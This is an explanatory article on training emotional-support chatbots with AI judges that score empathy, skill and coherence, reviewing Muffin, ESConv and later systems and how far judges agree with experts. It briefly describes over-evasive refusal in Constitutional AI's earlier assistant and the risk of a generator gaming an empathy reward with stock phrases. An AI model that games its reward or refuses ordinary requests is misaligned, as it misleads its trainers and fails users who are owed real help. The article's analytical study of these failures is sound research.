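# Training dialogue models on AI feedback about empathy, skill and coherence

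## What the method does and the problem it was built for

Training on AI feedback uses a second language model to improve a chatbot. The chatbot, called the generator, writes replies. The second model, called the judge, scores them, and the scores guide the generator's further training. Researchers have applied the method to chatbots that comfort people in distress, whose replies must show empathy and sound conversational skill while also making sense as answers. Each quality the judge scores separately is called a facet.

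*Muffin* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the kind of reply its method is meant to eliminate. A person tells a support chatbot that they are an alcoholic and have become obsessed with the thought of drinking. The supporter suggests thinking about something other than beer, and the person asks what that might be. The chatbot answers, "You can try to be normal. That is a great idea."

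Wang and colleagues object that the reply implies the person is abnormal now and doesn't address their feelings. They don't mention that the person asked for something to do and the reply suggests nothing. After training with their method, the same chatbot advises the person to be aware of their own mental health, which is kinder but still doesn't give them anything to do.

People hear such remarks from other people too. In *Perceived mental illness stigma among family and friends of young people*, an interview study, participants with depression recalled relatives and friends telling them to "snap out of it" or "just don't feel sad", when most had wanted someone to listen. A remark that isn't openly rude can also hurt through what it insinuates, as "normal" does. *Dysfunctional Social Support*, a paper on help between colleagues, argues that people have a low threshold for noticing threats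 to their self-image and react even to unstated insinuations.

Wang and colleagues call these failed attempts at support "unhelpful messages", a term from communication research. Such a message is meant to support someone but makes them feel worse or blocks progress on their problem. On this view, one flaw is often enough to spoil a reply. Another of their examples is about someone whose fiancé has just left and whose family is glad. One chatbot brings up therapy for people in bad relationships, with hardly any sympathy. A second sympathises, then suggests asking the fiancé's family. A third also sympathises, but gives unsolicited advice to talk to the parents.

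This definition sets a low bar, since it counts any reply that does no harm as helpful. Wang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Emotionally Intelligent Conversational Agents*, pairs Muffin, which reduces bad replies, with a separate method that raises user satisfaction.

It is also unclear how well people can tell which replies are bad. In research summarised in *Consoling the Bereaved*, 105 bereaved young adults ranked advice and attempts to play down their feelings as generally unhelpful, which fits the examples above. But *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* points out that most such research asks people what helped them, and that people may underrate support that is unpleasant but does them good. The same uncertainty applies to a judge that learns from human opinions of helpfulness, even if it reproduces those opinions accurately.

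### Emotional support conversation and ESConv

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined the task and introduced its standard dataset. In an emotional support conversation, a person arrives with a problem and a negative emotion, rated from 1 to 5 in intensity. The supporter knows none of this beforehand. The conversation is effective if the intensity has fallen by the end. Liu and colleagues meant the help a friend or relative gives, rather than professional counselling, and divided it into exploring the problem, comforting the person and suggesting action. They replaced "insight", the middle stage in the counselling theory they started from, with comforting because reinterpreting someone's feelings is risky for a supporter without much experience.

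Their dataset, ESConv, consists of typed conversations between paid crowdworkers. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. Pairs of workers produced 2,472 conversations, of which 1,053 passed quality checks, with about 30 messages in each. Average intensity fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it. Some of that drop is due to selection, since improvement was one of the criteria for keeping a conversation.

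ESConv has remained in use. A later release holds 1,300 conversations, according to *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025), and the review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) counted 330 citations by June 2025. Newer collections often have no human writers. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes one with 3,700 dialogues in which language models play both the person in distress and the supporter.

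### Why copying good replies is not enough

A language model writes a reply one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the reply, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its *i*-th word. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the words of a three-word reply, the reply has a probability of 0.18.

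Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a narrower set of examples. The usual way to fine-tune on ESConv is to adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to each message a human supporter wrote, called the reference reply. This works to some extent. When Liu and colleagues had people chat with two versions of a chatbot, 73 of 100 preferred the one fine-tuned on ESConv with labels for the supporter's strategy, and 20 preferred the one without fine-tuning.

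This training has no examples marked as bad. Suppose two generators both give the reference reply a probability of one in ten thousand, but the first spreads the rest over other decent replies while the second puts much of it on "try to be normal". Both get the same training loss on that example, because the loss depends only on the reference reply. Raising the probability of one reply must lower the probability of others, since the total is fixed, but nothing directs the reduction at the harmful ones.

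The ESConv dataset contains few bad examples. Help-seekers rated their supporters' messages during the conversations, and only about 4% of the 6,213 ratings were "bad" or "very bad". Plain fine-tuning ignores the ratings, so the model learns to imitate even the messages that help-seekers rated badly.

*Muffin* addresses this by collecting the generator's own replies, ten for each point in the training conversations, and separating the unhelpful ones from the rest. The unhelpful replies are mistakes the generator is likely to make. Sorting the replies by hand would be slow. ESConv has nearly 15,000 supporter messages, so ten replies for each message in the training portion comes to roughly 100,000. *Muffin*'s human raters needed about 40 seconds to compare two replies. At that pace, sorting all the replies in pairs would take more than 500 hours, and raters would have to repeat the work for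 every new generator.

### Where AI feedback came from

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, had already used a model for part of this work in *Constitutional AI*. The standard practice then was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies, a "preference model" learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score well with that model. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues instead wrote roughly ten principles and asked a language model which of two replies better fitted a principle. They used its answers as the training labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

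Bai and colleagues trusted the model because of a test on 438 pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. Large models that reasoned step by step did nearly as well on it as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Crowdworkers also preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels. But Bai and colleagues cautioned that AI supervision can keep working as models improve only if the supervising model's ability keeps pace and it stays aligned with its designers' goals.

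They had also seen harmlessness conflict with usefulness. Crowdworkers had rewarded their earlier assistant for evading harmful requests, and it learned to evade so often that it was not very useful.

Nearly two years before that, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, had built a system that rewarded empathy together with other qualities. PARTNER, as they named it, edits replies that volunteers have written on TalkLife, a peer-support site, by inserting or replacing sentences. A reward for empathy alone would invite a shortcut: attach "That must have been really hard for you" to everything. So the reward adds up four parts, each with its own weight:

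$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k r_k$$

The parts are the gain in empathy (*r<sub>1</sub>*, weight 1), fluency (*r<sub>2</sub>*, weight 10), coherence between sentences (*r<sub>3</sub>*, weight 0.1), and a measure of how closely the reply and the original post depend on each other, which penalises generic replies (*r<sub>4</sub>*, weight 0.1). A small classifier that is right about 80% of the time scores empathy from 0 to 6.

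These weights don't show how much each part matters, because the parts have different scales. PARTNER's average empathy gain was 1.64, with a weight of 1. Its average fluency, multiplied by 10, adds about 1.4. Coherence is a probability, so with a weight of 0.1 it can hardly add more than 0.1. PARTNER raised empathy more than any other system in the comparison (the next best gained 1.21), but it also had the lowest coherence. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low coherence to PARTNER's longer replies, which have more sentences to keep consistent. They may well be right, but coherence adds so little to the reward that training would not have done much to prevent the problem.

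### The procedure in five steps

Later systems differ in nearly every detail, but the work falls into the same steps.

1. Define the facets. Researchers decide which qualities matter and what failure in each looks like. Muffin has empathy, skill and coherence.
2. Build the judge. A language model learns from labelled examples, or simply receives written instructions, and gives each reply a facet score for every facet.
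3. Combine the scores into one label or number, the aggregated reward. In Muffin, a reply that fails on any facet is unhelpful.
4. Train the generator, so that well-judged replies become more probable than badly judged ones. Muffin does this by contrasting the two kinds directly; most of the 2026 systems discussed below use reinforcement learning.
5. Test the result, preferably with human raters and with judges that had no part in the training.

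The reply "Try to be normal" shows two ways this can go wrong. If the judge fails it for empathy but passes it for coherence, only the verdict "unhelpful" remains after step 3. A warm but off-topic reply would get the same verdict, and the generator is trained on the verdict without the reason. If the judge instead wrongly passes the reply on every facet, step 4 makes such replies more likely, and a test with the same judge would show an improvement. The method's value depends on how much information is lost in step 3 and how bad a judge can be before step 4 does harm.

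The second question already applies to the estimate of how large the original problem was. Wang and colleagues report that about 30% of the replies from MultiESC, one of the stronger chatbots of the time, were unhelpful under strict criteria, but that figure comes from their own judge.

### From a 90-million-parameter chatbot to general-purpose judges

The chatbot that recommended being normal was a version of BlenderBot, now outdated, with 90 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained generators with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their judge was Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model that scores three kinds of empathy and also simulates the user. The environment they adapted had used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they switched to Qwen to save money.

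Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) still use ESConv in *ESCRAG-R1*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-chat compare replies on seven measures, and kept 3,667 pairs in which one reply was at least as good on every measure and better on three or more. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs to give a single score, and used that score to train generators with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Models of this size make subtler mistakes. Liu, Hu and colleagues criticize replies that awkwardly add clinical technique to stock reassurance. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, are more concerned with timing, because advice that would help later in a conversation can make a person defensive while they are still upset. The team trains a 7-billion-parameter generator on separate rewards for emotional relief and for progress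 in thinking about the problem. Both rewards come from a simulated user whose state changes during the conversation.

This brings the reward closer to ESConv's own definition of success, which is based on how the person feels at the end of the conversation. Muffin's judge evaluates one reply at a time, and rewards of this kind are still common. *EmoLLM* (2026) reviews reinforcement learning for emotional dialogue and finds that most reward signals are rules of thumb or apply to single replies.

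The size gap between judge and generator has also shrunk. Muffin's judge had 7 billion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as its smallest generators, which had 90 million. In *MICA* the judge is about seven times the size of the largest generator, and in *ESCRAG-R1* the model that gives the scores during training is no bigger than the larger of the two generators it trains. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, and a judge may not need to write well to recognise a bad reply. Still, it was easier to assume the judge was competent when the generator was so much smaller.

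## Choosing the facets and collecting labelled examples

Before a judge can score replies, someone has to decide what it should look for and find examples that pass and fail. Wang and colleagues chose empathy, skill and coherence because earlier support chatbots had each concentrated on one or two and tended to neglect the rest. They took the examples for empathy and skill from other researchers' datasets and made those for coherence themselves.

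| Facet | Source of the labels | Examples (approx.) | A reply fails if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Crowdworkers' ratings of replies on Reddit, partly relabelled | 3,000 | shows none of three kinds of empathy |
| Skill | Counsellors' codes for sentences by professionals and Reddit users | 17,000 | advises without permission, confronts, gives orders or warns |
| Coherence | Real ESConv replies and altered versions of them | 12,000 | doesn't fit the conversation |

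### Empathy

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) describe three ways a written reply can show empathy. An emotional reaction expresses warmth, compassion or concern. An interpretation shows that the writer understands what the person feels or has been through. An exploration asks about feelings the person hasn't mentioned. They score each one 0 if it is absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong.

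Suppose someone writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack. "Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction, and "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one. "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation because the speaker claims to understand without showing it. "This must be terrifying" is a strong interpretation. "What happened?" is a weak exploration, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is a strong one.

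Eight crowdworkers, trained by phone, rated 10,143 pairs of posts and replies this way. Their agreement was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is good for a quality this subjective. Of the pairs, 3,081 came from Reddit, where the posts are public, and the rest came from TalkLife, which licensed its data to the researchers. Wang and colleagues used about 3,000 pairs, which matches the number from Reddit.

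In Muffin, a reply fails for empathy only if it scores 0 on all three kinds of empathy. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the reply to "I am upset" states only that sleeplessness can upset people. A rule requiring all three kinds would have been hard to apply to this dataset, because it would have failed at least the 84% of Reddit replies that contain no exploration. The drawback of the looser rule is that "I understand how you feel" is enough to pass.

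Sharma and colleagues gave a 0 to any reply that offers only advice or only information, since neither communicates empathy. Wang and colleagues relabel "no empathy" as "unhelpful", but a reply can help without expressing empathy. When a person asked what to think about instead of beer, one of the Muffin-trained chatbots answered, "Have you tried meditation?" That reply would get a 0 under the original labels, even though it gives the person the suggestion they asked for.

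So Wang and colleagues changed some of the labels. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 find conversations in which the person asked for advice, either openly ("any suggestions") or by implication ("I don't know what to do"). People then checked whether the reply offered something reasonable. If it did, the label became weak or strong empathy.

This makes the labels fairer but harder to learn. The same advice now passes after a request and fails without one, so the judge has to read the help-seeker's message as well as the reply. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that models tend to ignore the help-seeker's message when they predict Sharma and colleagues' labels. A judge that did the same couldn't tell requested advice from unrequested advice.

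Replies in which supporters describe their own troubles are also hard to score. Sharma and colleagues count "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified" as a strong interpretation, because it conveys understanding through a similar experience. Wang and colleagues give a supporter's remark about also feeling suicidal as an example of a reply with no empathy. The second remark probably leaves a distressed person worse off, but both supporters describe a similar experience of their own, and the three mechanisms don't explain why one remark should get the top score and the other a zero.

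### Skill

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change instead of pressuring them to. Supervisors assess counsellors with a list of codes for what a counsellor might say. In *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, Welivita and Pu (2022) adapted that list to 15 codes and hired 12 trained counsellors to apply them to 17,261 sentences. Professional counsellors wrote 9,893 of the sentences on the website CounselChat, and Reddit users wrote the rest.

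Wang and colleagues sort the codes into three groups. Replies in the first two pass.

- Adherent: advice with permission, encouragement, sympathy, and reminders that the choice is the person's own.
- Other: open and closed questions, paraphrases, information and self-disclosure.
- Non-adherent: advice without permission, confrontation, orders and warnings.

Just over a fifth of the sentences that received a final label (3,614 of 16,811) are non-adherent, and nearly two thirds of those are advice without permission. The judge's training in skill therefore depends heavily on whether the annotators could recognise permission, which they found difficult. In the first round, two annotators chose the same code for only 41% of sentences. Welivita and Pu then had the most reliable annotators settle the disputes, which raised agreement to 0.55 on the scale described above. On CounselChat, the annotators'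 most frequent confusions included advice with permission and advice without it, though only advice with permission passes. Unsolicited advice was also hard to separate from information. "Logging your cravings is important as cravings often lead to relapses" counts as information and passes, although most people would take it as a recommendation.

Between 21% and 22% of sentences were non-adherent among both the professionals and the Reddit users, and 77% of the professionals' advice came without permission. Welivita and Pu regard this as a mistake that even trained counsellors make. The codes may also be a poor fit for CounselChat, where people arguably give permission by posting questions for counsellors to answer. If so, some of the labels train the judge to penalise ordinary professional advice.

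Muffin's rule is most worrying when it is applied to warnings. Welivita and Pu illustrate that code with "Be careful, DO NOT stop taking meds without discussing with your doctor," which the rule would label unhelpful. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who feels worthless mentions that they have never contemplated suicide, and the supporter tells them to watch out for it as a possible sign of worsening depression. The remark is blunt and could easily put the person off, but it is also sound safety advice, and a generator trained on these labels learns to avoid it. The dataset contains only 113 warnings, so the judge has little chance to learn which ones are justified.

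Wang and colleagues accept closed questions and self-disclosure because they think both keep the conversation going and strengthen the relationship. This standard is lenient. Welivita and Pu cite research in which closed questions were rated lower for helpfulness, and they note that too many can make a person say less and less. Wang and colleagues also found that one of their small chatbots earned a high skill score partly by disclosing experiences, with lines such as "I've experienced something similar". Such lines are false when a chatbot says them, but none of the three facets covers honesty.

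Welivita and Pu coded single sentences, whereas Muffin's judge scores whole replies. A reply that opens with sympathy and ends with unsolicited advice would have two codes in the dataset, one favourable and one unfavourable. The judge has to choose one label for the whole reply, with no examples to show which to choose.

### Coherence

Wang and colleagues made their own dataset for coherence. They took about 4,000 replies by human supporters from ESConv and labelled them coherent. For each one, they added two incoherent replies. The first came from a different conversation. GPT-4 produced the second by changing key words in the original reply so that it contradicted the conversation or moved to another subject.

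In the paper's example, a person says they are always tired, and the supporter asks why. The swapped reply is about toxic management. The edited reply is, "Why are you asking me to explain when you are feeling exhausted?"

This is cheap and needs no annotators, but each method gives the judge cues that have little to do with coherence. A judge can spot most swapped replies from the topic alone. Some swapped replies must also be wrongly labelled incoherent, because "I'm sorry to hear that" fits nearly any conversation in ESConv. The edited replies are closer to real mistakes, but GPT-4 wrote them and crowdworkers wrote the originals, so a judge could learn to fail replies for GPT-4's style. In the example, the supporter writes "Please can you explain?", while the edited version ends with "Can you share your thoughts on this matter?"

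Generators' own errors differ from the manufactured ones. When the chatbot MultiESC replied to the person struggling with alcohol, it said that they wanted to be normal, which they hadn't said. The reply is otherwise on topic and sounds natural. Generators also repeat questions that the person has already answered. Neither method is designed to produce such errors. The judge's 93% accuracy on coherence comes from a test on the same manufactured kinds, so it is weak evidence that the judge can detect generators' own errors.

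The proportions of good and bad examples are also unrealistic. Two thirds of the coherence examples are bad, but the judge later labelled only 14% to 25% of the untrained chatbots' replies incoherent. Giving the judge mostly bad examples may make it label too many replies as bad.

### One label per example

Each example is labelled for only one facet. A Reddit reply rated for empathy has no skill code, and the manufactured replies have no empathy rating. The judge therefore learns three separate tasks, each with its own instructions, and performs all three on every new reply. The training data doesn't show how often a cold reply is also pushy. No one has checked any reply in the data on all three facets, although the final verdict of "unhelpful" depends on all three.

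The reported sizes don't add up either. The three datasets total about 32,000 examples, but Wang and colleagues give 22,000 for the merged set. Overall test accuracy is an average of the accuracies on the three facets, weighted by the number of examples in each, so the published accuracies can be used to estimate the makeup of the test set. They fit a set that is about a tenth empathy, just over half skill and the rest coherence, the same proportions as in the full 32,000. The smaller figure may be a misprint, or Wang and colleagues may have trimmed all three datasets by the same proportion. In both cases empathy has by far the fewest examples.

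### Other ways to divide a good reply

*EMPA* is a benchmark in which a model talks to a simulated user over many turns. Its developers, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), split empathy itself into three facets:

- Cognitive empathy means working out what drives the person's feelings and, where needed, helping them see the problem differently.
- Affective empathy means recognising and accepting the person's feelings, without exaggerated or formulaic displays.
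- Proactive empathy means leaving the person more able to act, for example by removing a psychological barrier.

The first two resemble Sharma and colleagues' interpretations and emotional reactions, but the standard is much higher. In Muffin, "I understand how you feel" is enough to keep a reply from failing, while *EMPA* gives the same sentence as a typical reason why weaker models fail with guarded users. *EMPA*'s judge marks progress and regress on every facet and points to the words that justify each mark. *MICA* takes its three kinds of empathy from this benchmark, so it has three scores for every reply, whereas Muffin's data has one label per example.

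*EMPA* replaced 98 replies with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon to test whether hollow replies would still score well. The benchmark's score, which gives more credit for meeting the person's greatest needs, fell in 82% of cases, and a simple weighted sum of the same marks fell in 86%. The facet definitions therefore seem to be enough to detect most hollow replies, even without the more elaborate formula. But these replies were deliberately bad, and a generator in training may produce subtler ones.

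Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) keep these three facets in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, but they share Bo and colleagues' concern with timing and argue that the importance of each facet changes during a conversation. Their labels therefore record which facet matters most at a given moment, rather than whether a reply is empathetic. They infer these labels from the strategy a good supporter used at that moment, and add 2,800 human choices between two replies. Muffin applies all three facets equally at every turn, with its treatment of requested advice as the main exception.

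In *FACES*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the scoring by stages. Their generator takes images as well as text as input and writes out its reasoning before replying. Small specialised models score how well the reasoning describes the images and the person's emotion. A language-model judge then scores three more facets from 1 to 5: situation (whether the generator has understood the person's circumstances), strategy (whether it plans a suitable and safe kind of support) and outcome (whether the final reply helps).

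Ren and colleagues chose facets that correspond to different kinds of failure, match identifiable passages in the generator's output and can be scored automatically. For a reply like "try to be normal", the scores could show whether the fault lay in the generator's account of the person's situation or in its choice of response. However, the situation and strategy scores apply to the written reasoning, which the person never sees. The judge also compares each passage with a reference answer, so a good strategy that differs from the reference may score lower. Even so, all three scores agreed fairly well with human ratings of 150 outputs, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.74.

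### What makes a facet usable

A facet is useful for training if the judge can observe it in the text, it is distinct from the other facets, and a reply can fail on it alone.

Sharma and colleagues measured the empathy a reply expresses, not the empathy its reader feels, because asking people in distress for ratings is difficult and carries ethical risks. They accepted expressed empathy as a substitute because psychotherapy research links it to good outcomes. Proactive empathy is harder to observe, since by definition it requires a real change in the person. In another experiment, the *EMPA* team kept 251 replies the same and changed only what the simulated user needed most. The score fell in 73% of cases, though often only slightly. A judge that scores the reply without knowing those needs would miss the difference, and real users don't come with a description of their needs.

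Muffin's facets partly overlap. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples of incoherence, the reply to "I am upset" is "Everyone can be happy. Can you tell me more?", which is at least as much a failure of empathy. Sympathy counts twice, as an emotional reaction under empathy and as an adherent code under skill. After the relabelling, giving advice on request also counts twice. *EMPA* treats its three facets as perpendicular axes, which makes them mathematically independent. But this independence is an assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with the definition of proactive empathy, which has to build on understanding and validation.

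Despite the overlap between Muffin's facets, replies do seem to fail them separately. For MultiESC, the judge failed 16.6% of replies on empathy, 9.3% on skill and 14.6% on coherence. If no reply had failed more than one facet, 40.5% would have been unhelpful in total. The actual figure was 30%, so at least 65% of the unhelpful replies failed exactly one facet, and a judge that checked only one would have missed many of them. Some of these single failures may be the judge's own mistakes, though, since random errors on three separate questions would also tend to fall on different replies.

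*FACES* has similar evidence with a similar weakness. Ren and colleagues found that 65% of 1,829 outputs had a good average score for understanding but very low scores for strategy and outcome. That suggests a generator can understand someone and still not help them. But good understanding scores are easy to get. The emotion score is based on the similarity between the generator's description and the reference, rescaled so that two unrelated sentences get about 0.5 out of 1. Part of the gap between understanding and helping may therefore come from how Ren and colleagues set the scales.

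## Building the judge and measuring its errors

Researchers build judges in three main ways. They can ask a general-purpose model whether a reply is empathetic, using a short prompt that doesn't define the word. They can fine-tune a smaller model on labelled examples, so that it learns the labellers' standard along with their mistakes. Or they can give a general model written criteria for each score, often with a few scored examples. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses the third method. Its judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gets separate instructions and examples for each of six qualities, such as validating emotions and giving unsolicited advice.

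Wang and colleagues chose fine-tuning for Muffin because they found that good prompts took a great deal of effort to design.

### Muffin's judge

The judge is LLaMA, a model from Meta. For each facet, it gets a prompt that describes the facet, gives the conversation and the supporter's last message, and lists the permitted answers:

- Empathy: no communication, weak communication or strong communication, whichever is the highest level among the three kinds of empathy.
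- Skill: adherent, non-adherent or other.
- Coherence: yes or no.

The judge distinguishes weak from strong empathy, but both pass, so Muffin immediately discards the difference.

The skill prompt confuses the supporter with the help-seeker. It defines unsolicited suggestions as those made without "the Supporter's prior consent", although the consent has to come from the help-seeker, and it makes the same mistake when it describes autonomy and confrontation. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples can correct for a bad definition, but an untuned model has only the prompt to go on. If GPT-4 received the same prompt, its results probably understate how well it can judge skill.

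Adjusting all 7 billion parameters would have been expensive, so Wang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying its input by large matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has only 8 columns and *A* only 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Training changes only the numbers in *A* and *B*. This limits the changes training can make, but the limited range is usually enough for sorting replies into two or three classes.

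### What the test results mean

Wang and colleagues compared their judge with three untuned models around the start of 2024. Each cell below shows accuracy, then F1, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA, untuned | LLaMA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 81.9 / 54.9 | 69.6 / 61.6 | 19.1 / 16.0 | 83.5 / 74.1 |
| Skill | 69.6 / 53.2 | 79.0 / 66.1 | 85.0 / 45.9 | 90.4 / 81.8 |
| Coherence | 33.5 / 25.3 | 78.8 / 72.6 | 33.3 / 25.0 | 93.0 / 92.1 |
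| All three pooled | 57.1 / 42.0 | 78.0 / 77.2 | 59.1 / 41.0 | 90.7 / 89.9 |

All four models are obsolete, so the table gives little evidence about whether tuning beats prompting today. It is still useful for learning how to read a judge's test results.

On skill, the untuned LLaMA was more accurate than GPT-4 but useless as a judge, because it caught almost none of the bad replies. It almost always answered "other", which counts the reply as acceptable, and it was right 85% of the time because 85% of the test replies were acceptable.

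F1 exposes this. For each class it combines precision (the share of replies given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of replies deserving the label that get it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A judge that passes every reply has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1 on acceptable replies, which gives an F1 of 0.92. Its F1 on unhelpful replies is 0. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.459, which matches the published figure.

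The same arithmetic gives error rates that Wang and colleagues don't report. If 15% of the skill examples are unhelpful, an accuracy of 90.4% and an F1 of 81.8% imply that the tuned judge catches about 72% of the unhelpful ones and that about a third of its flags are false alarms. Its results on empathy are worse. GPT-3.5 passed most replies and still got 82% right, which suggests that few replies in the test fail, and the other figures in that row fit a failure rate of about 19%. At that rate, a judge that passed everything would have an accuracy of 81%, close to the tuned model's 83.5%. The tuned model catches about 61% of the replies without empathy, but more than 40% of its flags are wrong. On coherence, it catches 95% of the manufactured errors and wrongly fails about one in nine of the genuine replies.

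The 90.7% in the bottom row only pools the three tests, since no example has a label for more than one facet. It is not the accuracy of the final verdict (helpful or unhelpful), though Wang and colleagues' label for the row, "aggregated feedback", makes it look that way.

The final verdict is likely to be less accurate for good replies, since a faultless reply must pass all three of the judge's checks. If the error rates above held for real conversations, and errors on different facets were independent, about 26% of faultless replies would fail at least one check. That is uncomfortably close to the 30% of MultiESC's replies that the judge labelled unhelpful.

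The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, judging by the one direct check of the final verdict. An annotator read 200 replies, some from ESConv and some from chatbots, and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. On the other 24, the judge tended to be stricter than the annotator.

Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 200 replies the judge flagged. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it flagged 70, that 20 of those were false alarms, and that it missed 4 bad replies:

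| | Annotator: unhelpful | Annotator: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unhelpful | 50 | 20 |
| Judge: acceptable | 4 | 126 |

Agreement is 88%, as in the real check. But only 50 of the 70 "unhelpful" labels (71%) are correct, compared with 97% of the "acceptable" labels. The judge's labels would also put the share of bad replies at 35%, compared with 27% for the annotator's.

Even a judge that passed everything would agree with this annotator 73% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can make judges look much more consistent than they are when one class dominates. The usual remedy is a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

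$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. In the example, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.57, so kappa is 0.72. For the judge that passes everything, kappa is 0.

### How far experts agree about empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) measures how well experts agree with one another and uses that as the standard for models, because what counts as good agreement depends on the task. A kappa of 0.72 would be poor for counting words but very good for judging whether someone sounds understanding.

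The study used 50 conversations with human supporters from each of four datasets and asked 21 questions about them in total. The experts were three co-authors: two senior communication professors and a junior scholar whom one of them had trained. The models received a description of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores. Crowdworkers had also rated the conversations, mostly for earlier studies.

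Kumar and colleagues measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. Gemini isn't necessarily better than an expert, because the researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which smooths out individual quirks.

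The results vary a great deal from question to question:

| Did the supporter... | Experts with each other | Model with experts |
|---|---|---|
| explore the person's feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| encourage them to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| stay relevant? | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| dismiss their emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 |
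| communicate understanding? | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Experts agree most about easily identified features, such as a question or a piece of advice, and least about whether a supporter has shown understanding, which is one of the three kinds of empathy Muffin's judge has to detect.

Two of the model's weakest results, on dismissing emotions and on relevance, matter for Muffin. "Try to be normal" dismisses someone's emotions, and relevance is the closest item in the list to coherence. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 conversations, probably with few clear failures. Still, the 0.23 on relevance is another reason to distrust the 93% that Muffin's judge achieved on manufactured incoherence.

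Muffin's judge learned empathy from crowdworkers' labels of Reddit conversations. Kumar and colleagues compared a sample of those labels with their experts' ratings. Agreement was 0.70 on emotional reactions but 0.37 on interpretations. The crowdworkers found strong interpretations in half of the conversations, while the experts found them in a fifth. Muffin's pass mark requires only weak empathy, which limits the damage from this overrating.

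One supporter in the study wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one called it validating, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, one thought it showed understanding, and one agreed with the experts.

The experts may still be wrong about what helps. In the one dataset where recipients had rated the replies, crowdworkers matched the recipients better than the experts did on six of nine questions (median agreement of 0.33, against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both be generous raters. Even so, a judge trained to agree with experts could fail replies that people in distress would have welcomed.

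Later studies have found similar levels of agreement. Zhan and colleagues applied six of the same questions to single replies instead of whole conversations, and their judge's agreement with experts was again 0.58. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts agreed well on whether a reply soothed the person (0.80) but not on whether it endorsed the person's view (0.40). Two model judges' agreement with the experts' average was between 0.63 and 0.72.

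### Warm replies that say little

The agreement figures don't show models' tendency to favour generic warmth, which is more worrying for training. *HEART* (2026) had people and models choose between pairs of supportive replies. Models agreed with people 78.7% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other. On emotionally ambiguous cases, agreement fell to 61.3%, and when models and people disagreed, the models were more likely to favour warm replies with nothing specific to the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

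*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found the same inflation in scores. Four general models and experts with psychiatric training rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages. All four models overrated empathy, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

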